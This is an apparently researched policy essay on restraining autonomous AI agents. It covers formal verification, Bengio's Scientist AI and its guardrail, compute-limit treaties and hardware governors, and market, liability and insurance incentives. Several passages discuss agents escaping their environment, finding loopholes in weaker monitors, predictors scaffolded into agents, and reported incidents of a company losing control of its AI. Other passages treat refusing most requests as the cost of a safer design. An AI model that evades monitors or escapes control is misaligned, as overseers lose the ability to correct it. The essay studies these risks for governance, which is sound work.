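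For well-specified software, formal guarantees already add little to the cost of development and may eventually reduce it. Lorica suggests that proofs could speed up AI programming. In lean-zip, for example, an agent can try any shortcut as long as it can still prove that users get their data back. ARIA has moved Safeguarded AI towards this kind of software, and is spending £22 million on eight projects to verify software and hardware. Customers may still not be willing to pay for verified products.

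For physical systems such as grids, whoever builds the first good world model bears most of the added expense of formal guarantees. Ammann points out that developers can reuse a world model and a specification when they replace the AI. A public body could also pay for the world model once and give it to every company, which would reduce the expense for all of them. Each grid would still need its own measurements, and engineers would have to update the model whenever someone built a new power station.

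General assistants are at the other extreme. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on how particular people will behave. A reader of the Alignment Forum post asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if developers used powerful AI only for tasks they could formally verify. Nobody has a good estimate, but the share is probably small for now, because most office work involves persuading, advising or serving people. A company that put a strict gatekeeper around its general assistant today would have to refuse almost every customer request.

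## Restraint: laws and treaties against unguarded agents

A company is unlikely to refuse most of its customers' requests while its rivals accept them. If a safer design requires that many refusals, it needs a law that also restrains the company's rivals. Such a law would have to forbid unguarded agents, which act without a gatekeeper, a guardrail or a person checking what they do. It would have to define which systems it forbids, provide a way to detect people who build them anyway, cover every developer able to build them, and last until the safer designs have caught up.

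Laws and treaties need to cover more than the leading developers because the leaders are not far ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The US lead over China now looks smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, is about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

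Keeping a treaty in force long enough may be even harder. Dalrymple hoped in 2024 that the safe path would take less than 15 years. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, through a change of government or a quarrel between its members, it would have only a 46% chance of lasting 15 years. For a 90% chance, the annual risk of collapse would have to be about 0.7%.

### Where to draw the line

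A ban on all agents would be the simplest law, but it would cover systems that hardly anyone expects to take over the world, such as a self-driving car that can only drive. Such a car is an agent by Bengio and colleagues' definition because it takes thousands of actions to reach a destination.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) avoids this problem by restricting the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A developer could train a self-driving car freely, because the car is strong only in autonomy, but would face safety requirements before putting it on the road. Scher and colleagues at MIRI reach a similar result by letting the body that runs their treaty authorise training above the general limit for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

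An exception for narrow agents needs inspectors, because a product described as narrow may contain a general model. For example, a car company might start with a general model that understands text and images and then train it to drive. A regulator who had only the company's description of the product might miss this, but under the MIRI draft, inspectors could examine the training code and data.

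A predictor is harder to regulate when scaffolding can turn it into an agent. Suppose a law bans companies from training systems that pursue goals, and a company gets a licence for a Scientist AI because it only answers questions. A customer then adds a few lines of code that run it in a loop as an agent. Inspectors who re-examined the model would find what they had approved. The agent consists of the model and the customer's code together, so a rule that covers only the model's design would not prevent this.

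The rule could instead cover any model that people could easily turn into an agent. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can easily adapt to long tasks without oversight, and an AI counts as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. This closes the loophole, but it also covers Scientist AI, so the law would treat the safer design much like the agents it was meant to replace. Aguirre also exempts systems with a guarantee of safety, but to qualify, the owner would have to guarantee that nobody could add the code that would make the system an agent.

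### Policing use

A rule about use would forbid running the loop without a guardrail or human approval. It would come closer to banning what the law is meant to prevent, but it would be much harder to enforce because the loop runs on an ordinary laptop. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories.

A company that serves its model over the internet can at least look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of queries an hour, each containing the result of the last. But a laboratory whose staff review every step might produce the same pattern, and someone running a forbidden agent could spread the queries over many accounts. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much review is enough. Requiring a person to approve every step would rule out most coding agents, but most actions would go unreviewed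 if only the riskiest steps needed approval.

After a harmful action, investigators would need to identify the system responsible. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. Even now, a "single" agent often consists of several copies of several models.

No company controls how people use a model they have downloaded. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot stop people from using models already released. Their draft instead limits retraining of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation) and requires a report and approval above 10^22 FLOP.

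These limits could prevent someone from making an old model much more capable, but teaching a model to act can take far less computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens from records of agents at work would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.6% of the amount that triggers a report. Scaffolding involves no training, and the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters.

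Some proposals would regulate risk directly instead of defining agents. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that laboratories could build even general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. This would reward Scientist AI or a verified system for being safe, whatever its design. But nobody can confirm such a small risk by watching a system run, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. Running 150,000 copies for one year would be a poor substitute, because the copies share faults and might all fail in circumstances that did not arise that year. The regulator would therefore have to rely on a theoretical argument for safety, and experts disagree about such arguments.

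### Three blueprints

Agency is hard to define and harder to police, so the most detailed plans restrict things that inspectors can observe more easily. Aguirre proposes limiting AI systems to 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running. The second limit is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips, so it would stop enormous operations but not a single agent. The training total includes the computation behind the training data. Developers could not escape the limit by training a small model on a large model's answers, because the large model's total would count toward the small model's.

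Below these limits, Aguirre relies partly on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not negligent. It would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe would be exempt, and most of the safe-by-design proposals aim to build systems of at least one of these kinds. Liability would reduce the safety tax by making unguarded agents more expensive.

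However, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $500 billion would expect to pay at most $500 million of that. Aguirre would also hold executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Personal liability is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom a court can reach and who expect courts to exist after the catastrophe. These gaps in liability are a good reason to have the computing limits as well.

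*A Narrow Path* comes from the campaign group ControlAI, whose founder, Andrea Miotti, used to work at Conjecture. The plan begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would ban AIs that improve other AIs and systems that can escape from their environment, and would require models to be bounded and predictable, much like the systems Conjecture promised. International institutions would then keep geopolitical rivalry from undoing the ban. Scientists would develop the foundations for "transformative AI under human control", including safe-by-design engineering, only in the last phase.

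This order supplies what Conjecture's original announcement lacked, because the faster developers stop first and the slower design then has time to finish. Twenty years would also be long enough for Dalrymple's safe path. The weakness is that the bans depend on what a system can do, which its developers may not know until they have trained it. If a regulator first learns that a model can escape when it does so, the ban is too late to prevent the escape. The ban on AIs that improve other AIs is also hard to define, because ordinary coding assistants help AI researchers too.

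Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do. Their treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, US and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone who broke these limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

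Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and, even at full speed, about two years to perform 10^24. A group small enough to escape monitoring is therefore too slow for most forbidden runs.

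Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce than a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it permits training runs a thousand times larger. With H100s working at half their maximum speed, finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 260 chips, which would cost some $8 million at the 2025 price and could fit in a modest building. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes about 260,000 chips, which would cost about $8 billion.

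Better algorithms would also weaken either limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and a model that takes 10^24 today would take 70 seconds on one H100 in 15 years. The trend probably won't continue that long, especially if a treaty restricts the experiments behind it, but even a few more years would undermine a fixed limit.

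Aguirre suggests that the international agency could lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve. This works until the limit is low enough to cover computers that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient or more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They call banning research "normally a bad idea". A secret group of 20 researchers would also be much harder to find than a data centre.

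A treaty strict enough to hold agents back until a safer design is ready could also block that design through its research ban. Training a full Scientist AI from scratch would require new methods, which would not be on the treaty's approved list, and might well take more than 10^24 FLOP. Its developers would need a special exception, which either the United States or China could veto.

| | *Keep the Future Human* | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft treaty |
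|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running above 10^20 FLOP per second | AIs that improve AIs, can escape or are unpredictable | Training above 10^24 FLOP; frontier research |
| Main means of enforcement | Chips that need permission to run; liability | National laws, then international oversight | Declared sites, inspectors and intelligence services |
| Who moves first | United States | Individual countries | United States and China |
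| Duration | Until countries agree that it is safe to go further | At least 20 years | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |
| Scaffolding | Counts what a model can easily become | Counts what the system can do | Mostly outside the rules |

Scaffolding is a smaller problem for the MIRI treaty than the last row suggests, because the treaty is meant to keep models too weak to be catastrophic in any scaffold. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more invasive. Acting before then is probably the best practical answer to the scaffolding loophole, but the treaty loses much of its value if such a model already exists when countries sign it.

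### Chips that refuse to run forbidden code

Hardware could enforce some of these rules. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a chip would run a program only if it came with a proof of compliance. Aguirre describes a simpler scheme, in which chips in any cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would license a certain amount of computation at a time, so it could turn an AI off by not renewing the licence. Aguirre compares the built-in controls to the security features of modern phones.

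The governor checks how much computation a customer uses, and perhaps what for, but does not need a proof that the program is safe, so the scheme is much more practical than proof-checking chips but also weaker. Neither kind of chip easily solves the scaffolding problem, because the chip runs the model while the loop that makes the model an agent can run on an ordinary computer elsewhere. A proof that ruled this out would have to cover every machine that receives the model's answers, and those machines would need compliant chips too.

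Hardware enforcement also depends on only a handful of companies making specialised AI hardware, which is already the case. But most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules without joining the treaty, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

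Governments would also have to regulate the chips people already own, not only new ones. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose the world has chips equal to 10 million H100s and governments find 99% of them. The remaining 1%, equal to 100,000 H100s, could carry out about 380 runs of 10^24 FLOP at once in 90 days, though they would provide less than 40% of the chips needed for a single run of 10^27. A software update that added controls would not reach the missing chips, because their owners could decline to install it.

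Finally, enforcement would require that few chips go missing on the way from the factory. Smuggling is already a problem under today's much narrower American export controls. PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang, whose company designs most of the leading AI chips, now believes people are smuggling computers that contain them. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, losing one shipment of a few hundred chips could matter. Owners would also have to be unable to remove the controls on their chips or feed them false information. Scher and colleagues do not think the technology is ready, and would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

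### Whether safe benefits make agreement easier

A treaty also needs countries that are willing to sign it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a safe way to get AI's benefits would make them more willing. Without one, a country that renounces powerful agents gives up almost everything those agents could do for it. With a Scientist AI, it could still have new medicines, better materials and good forecasts, so the sacrifice is smaller:

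cost of complying = value of agents − value of safe AI

Suppose agents would be worth 100 a year to a country, and it expects to lose 50 a year through accidents and sanctions if it breaks the treaty. Without safe AI, the country gives up 100 by complying, so it does better to cheat. If safe AI provides 70, the country gives up only 30 and does better to comply.

Agents may still earn more than safe AI, however, and the decision to comply depends on the absolute difference, which can grow even if the safer design improves at the same rate. If the value of agents doubles from 100 to 200 and that of safe AI from 70 to 140, complying means giving up 60 instead of 30. The country will then cheat unless the expected loss from cheating has also risen above 60. More capable agents may well be more dangerous, which would raise that loss, but governments would have to recognise the danger. The value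 of agents has recently risen very fast on work that consists of taking actions, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The argument is weakest for military rivals. A country that fears a neighbour's autonomous weapons won't be reassured by better cancer drugs that both of them have. If only one has agents, it may win a war, and no shared benefit makes up for that. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, would therefore be harder to persuade with the benefits of safe AI than countries that mainly want growth and better medicine.

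The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides of this argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft, has 191 parties and offers them the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Sharing the benefits persuaded nearly every country, but not the ones that most wanted the bomb. That was a considerable success in limiting nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues regard even one exception for superintelligence as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war.

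Benefits are a stronger incentive to stay in a treaty if a country loses them when it leaves. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that left would lose access to these chips while it tried to build its own agents. But nobody can take back a Scientist AI that a country has downloaded. If its developers released it freely, they would spread the benefits as widely as possible, but they would give up this form of pressure and give everyone a predictor they could scaffold into an agent.

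Aguirre makes a broader version of Bengio's argument. He says that AI tools could provide "almost everything" people want from AI, and that humanity could still build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer. "Almost everything" greatly understates what that delay would mean for someone who is already ill.

Others put more weight on the danger than on the benefits. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If leaders believed this, their expected loss from cheating would be enormous, and they would hardly need safe AI as an inducement. Scher and colleagues think political will would follow if leaders understood the risk, but in 2025 they judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government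 was worried enough. ARIA's programme once aimed at a global consensus, but ARIA now considers one less likely. The benefits of safe AI would help most if leaders took the danger seriously but would not give up 100 to avoid it.

### The law in late 2026

No major government has adopted anything close to these blueprints. The most prominent American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

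Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

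All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. They might still discover dangerous behaviour that a company had missed or played down. But the accord covers only six American companies and does not limit what they may build. Individual developers' promises to slow down do not bind other developers either, and some customers have already brought an antitrust suit over those promises.

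Congress has considered stronger measures. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes three bills with support from both parties:

- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Representatives Lieu and Moran would require a "kill switch" that a person can use to shut a system down.
- Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed a comprehensive law, the FRONTIER Act.

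An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A separate Senate draft went further and would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

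Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a particular problem for the safe-by-design plans, which are meant to prevent systems whose danger may become clear only after someone has built and run them for some time.

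President Trump is another obstacle. In September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and that China's president had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Whether or not he is right about China, he has little reason to offer restraint if he believes this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which improves the prospects for legislation, but Trump could still veto it.

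The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already sets binding rules. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but it exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the secret state projects that worry Scher and colleagues.

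In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution setting up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess the evidence but not prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot bind anyone. Both could help governments reach the common view of the danger that a treaty would need, but they fall far short of a system that puts inspectors in data centres. There is some public pressure for stronger measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

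None of these measures restrains agency specifically. The American proposals mainly concern evaluation, shutdown and harm, and would apply to an agent and a pure predictor alike. The EU comes closest, because its regulators may consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether one below the compute threshold poses a systemic risk. A model they designate would face duties, not a ban. Under the EU's presumption, a Scientist AI trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would face those duties automatically, while an agent trained with 5 × 10^24 would face them only if regulators singled it out.

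## Competition: whether safer designs could win the market

If governments will not ban unguarded agents, a safer design might still displace them by being the better product. It would have to be good enough, cheap enough and available early enough that nobody who could build or buy an unsafe agent would prefer one.

In the earlier game between two developers, a developer that alone sold agents took 80 of a market worth 100. Suppose the safer design improves until a lone seller of agents gets only 45. Each developer now earns more from the safer design whatever its rival does, so it has reason to choose that design even if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is zero. Developers would then not have to trust each other or agree about the danger, which are two of the hardest parts of restraint.

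### Most customers or all of them

Customers have different needs, so a product can win most of a market without winning all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 companies choose between the two products, and the safer design is worth 10% more to them on average. Some companies mainly want forecasts and others want fast cyber defence, so this advantage varies between them, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 9,770 companies then choose the safer design, and about 230 do better with an unguarded agent. With the same spread, the average advantage would have to rise to nearly 19% to bring the expected number choosing the unguarded agent below one.

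Winning most customers still helps, because frontier models are expensive to train. If an unguarded agent cost $5 billion to train and the 230 holdouts each paid $1 million a year, few investors would fund it. But if the training cost fell by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for computation, the same agent would cost about $185 million after three years, less than the $230 million the holdouts would pay in one year. In this example, winning most of the market delays the unsafe agent by a few years.

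Some builders, such as armies and criminal groups, do not need customers, so their reasons to build unsafe agents may not change even if safer designs win 98% of the market. The danger ends only when nobody who can build an unsafe agent has a reason to do so.

### Bengio's commercial case

Bengio argued that a Scientist AI could be competitive in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. He thinks companies take excessive risks because they don't know how to both stay competitive and strongly guarantee safety. If a technique let them do both, he thinks most would adopt it out of self-interest.

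Bengio argues that Scientist AI could be such a technique because it requires few changes. It would learn from the same raw data as current models, with labels that separate what people said from a small set of established facts, such as computer-checked proofs and the outputs of programs. Developers would change the training objective but keep their network designs and most of their methods. If someone found a good way for models to keep learning after training, Scientist AI could use that too. He therefore doesn't expect its cost to be "really significantly different".

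That estimate applies to a Scientist AI that replaces an ordinary model. A company that used one to monitor its existing agent would have to train two models, and Bengio accepted Wiblin's estimate that this would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio also said that a monitor needs less computation than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. How much cheaper the monitor could safely be is an open question, and the answer could greatly affect the total cost.

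Bengio also believes that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models. It would be trained to explain its data through causes, and causes tend to stay the same when circumstances change. A model that has learned why a bridge carries its load should cope better with an unfamiliar bridge than one that has learned what engineers usually write about bridges. Scientist AI's reasoning would also consist of separate statements, each with a probability, so a weak step should be easier to find.

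Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it gave them better models. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their present methods. Both explanations are plausible, but the companies' lack of interest is still some evidence against a large capability gain, since they have strong reasons to look for one.

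Even if Scientist AI were more capable than ordinary models, its advantage might not last. If it can borrow almost everything from those models, a rival could also copy its causal reasoning, leave out the guardrail and train the result to pursue goals. The safer design would keep its lead only if the features that made it more capable also made it safe. Bengio thinks honesty does both, but refusing dangerous requests clearly doesn't make a model more capable. He says governments would still have to regulate, because some companies would do the wrong thing even if a safe alternative existed.

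### Turning the predictor into an agent

Customers want agents, and a system that only answers questions lacks much of their value. Bengio proposes to solve this by building an agent out of the predictor. He stated this aim early, writing in *Introducing LawZero*, the post that announced the organisation, that he eventually wanted to use the predictor to design safe agents as well as guardrails.

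For each possible action, software queries the predictor for the probability that the action will achieve the user's goal and the probability that it will cause harm. Suppose an AI agent has to restore a company's website. Restarting the server has an 80% chance of working and a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, while rewriting the database has a 95% chance of working and a 3% chance of causing damage. If the limit on risk is 1%, the agent restarts the server. The safety tax on this task is the 15-percentage-point reduction in the chance of success.

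Bengio's group described this same loop in 2025 as a way to undo the non-agentic design, but LawZero would build the loop itself and try to carry the predictor's safety over to the agent.

The main difficulty is that a search for good actions also tends to find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates the harm of one action in 1,000. An agent that considers 10,000 actions will come across about ten of these, and if dangerous shortcuts are often effective, the action it ranks highest may well be one of the ten. Bengio proposes using a single neural network to choose actions and judge their harm, and training it not to favour actions whose risk it is unsure about. The network would also estimate how far to trust its answers, so that software could reject an action when the estimate of harm was unreliable.

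Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees could be reused for the agent, but that the agent was the most ambitious part of the programme and might take "more years than months". Wiblin writes in his summary of the interview that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. If time is short, Bengio plans to release rougher versions first, starting with the guardrail. These would have weaker guarantees but could reduce risk while work on the agent continued.

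### What the safety case covers

LawZero released the promised mathematics in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, where each group contains all possible predictors that meet the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is 10 billion, the limit rises to 1%.

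Bengio and Richardson's group expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and a random network is very unlikely to produce such a pattern. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements. A dangerous predictor might share some harmless-looking feature with accurate ones, and training would then favour it by accident. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect.

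The safety case leaves out several things that a buyer would care about:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- hostile inputs designed to trick the system
- several predictors that interact
- agents built on top of the predictor

The last omission matters most for the market argument because most customers want agents, and LawZero has not published a guarantee for agents built on its predictor. In April, Bengio described an agent with the same kind of guarantees as the predictor. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) stated that the safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and described such systems as current research.

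The same announcement says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the predictor's probabilities, since an honest estimate is both safer and more accurate than a dishonest one, but there is a trade-off between safety and sales. When the system is unsure whether an answer could do harm, it withholds the answer, and a customer who needed it may go to a competitor. Bengio expects the system to be less certain about people and society than about mathematics, because its data contain few established facts about them. Much office work consists of dealing with people, so the system might refuse most often in its largest market.

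### What exists so far

Most of the case for Scientist AI still rests on theory. In the safety paper, Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the software that would label the training data but do not give a finished algorithm. Their accuracy claims describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. They also assume, subject to testing, that the predictor can learn what "true" means from proofs and measurements and then apply it to psychology or politics. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing".

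In the April interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero could run. It could train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Nobody has yet compared agents with non-agents, and this experiment would do so or come close. LawZero could also continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether it became more honest without becoming less capable.

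Early attempts at the second experiment had a measurement problem. Bengio said that most downloadable models scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score might therefore mean that training for honesty made the model less capable, or only that the original score was too high. Until LawZero can tell which, the size of the safety tax will remain unknown.

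The versions that LawZero can afford also differ from the one that would have to win the market:

| Version | Who could pay for it | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Small predictor trained from scratch | LawZero | Covers it if the training meets the assumptions |
| Existing model with further training | LawZero | Tests only; the guarantee no longer applies |
| Full-size predictor trained from scratch | Companies, governments or large donors | Covers it if the training meets the assumptions |
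| Full-size agent | Companies, governments or large donors | Still in development |

An early customer could therefore have a guarantee or a highly capable model, but not both. Bengio thinks the model with further training would probably be safe enough even without the guarantee. He may be right, but a buyer would be relying on tests, as buyers of ordinary models already do.

### What LawZero can spend

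LawZero had US$30 million when it launched in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by that August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In February 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). Nvidia has also donated computing resources, but LawZero (2026) did not give their value in its July announcement.

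This is a large sum for a non-profit that had about 40 staff in July, but very small next to its competitors' budgets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, and more than $600 billion together. At that rate, they spend as much as LawZero's whole commitment about every three hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat because capital spending includes warehouses and data centres that serve other businesses, but it also understates the gap because LawZero's money has to last for more than a year.

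Bengio thinks hundreds of millions is enough for LawZero to build a proof of concept, though he called even that "peanuts" beside the leading companies' resources. He expects the proof of concept to persuade others to spend the billions needed for a full-size model. The market argument therefore depends on a large company or a group of governments deciding to fund that model.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might be the most willing to adopt Scientist AI. If Scientist AI offered a 10% chance of leading the market, a company with a 40% chance using ordinary methods would keep using them, but a company with only a 3% chance would do better to switch. Bengio found this plausible but would prefer a coalition of governments, which could treat safety as a public good and would prevent any one company or country from controlling the most powerful AI. Middle powers such as Canada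 and Germany have little hope of beating the leading companies with ordinary methods, so they have less to lose from trying a different approach.

A coalition that pays for AI because the public needs it is no longer relying on the market. Its members would have to agree on who pays and who controls the result. Much of the current support also has another motive. The Canadian government describes its alliance with Germany as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and reduce dependence on others' technology. A domestic agent without safeguards would serve those aims just as well.

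### Liability and insurance

Governments could also change what customers and developers pay for unsafe agents without banning them. Bengio suggested in the interview that liability could make investing in safety profitable even in the short term.

Liability can lead a company to choose a safer design only if that design is already close to competitive. Suppose an unguarded agent saves a company $10 million a year more than the safer design would, and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $100 million. With no liability, the company buys the agent. If it has to pay for the accident, its expected cost is $2 million a year, so it still buys the agent. It would choose the safer design only if that design improved enough to cut the difference in savings below $2 million.

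Developers already face some legal risk. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its AI, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A large judgment would give every developer a clearer idea of what such incidents cost. But a developer can reduce these costs by testing the same agents more carefully, without changing their design.

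Insurance spreads the cost of liability and can reward caution. If a company would pay $3 million a year to insure an unguarded agent but $1 million to insure a safer one, it has a reason to choose the safer one even if it never has an accident. Insurers now seem to be avoiding the risk rather than pricing it. Patriquin (2026) writes in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that major insurers have balked at covering losses related to AI. If they refuse to cover any AI, all of it becomes less attractive and the safer design gains no advantage.

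To offer a discount, an insurer needs evidence that the safer design causes fewer losses. If unguarded agents cause an accident in 2% of companies each year and safer ones in 1%, an insurer would have to observe about 2,300 companies using each design for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large insurers could do this for ordinary errors such as wrong payments, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy. Insurance would therefore favour designs that make fewer everyday mistakes, which may or may not be the designs least likely to escape human control.

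### Public procurement and regulated buyers

Governments are also customers, and could refuse to buy AI that lacks a convincing safety case. Suppose, for illustration, that they buy 15% of all AI services and that a developer has to choose one design for its whole business. If it sells unguarded agents, it loses the public contracts and keeps only its private sales, which are 85% of its potential revenue. If it sells the safer design, it keeps the public contracts but loses some private sales. The safer design brings in more revenue if it loses less than about 18% of those private sales.

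However, most developers could sell the safer design to ministries and unguarded agents to everyone else. Government procurement would then add a safer product to the market without removing the unguarded ones. A government could refuse to buy anything from a company that also sold unguarded agents, but it might then have few suppliers left, and its own armed forces might ask for an exemption.

Government procurement would probably help more at an early stage. LawZero needs customers who will tolerate a weaker product while it improves, and a government can promise to buy a product before it exists. The Canadian and German money pays for research and does not include such a promise. According to Patriquin, LawZero had not decided by July what it would eventually sell, though it planned to start with a guardrail for other companies' models.

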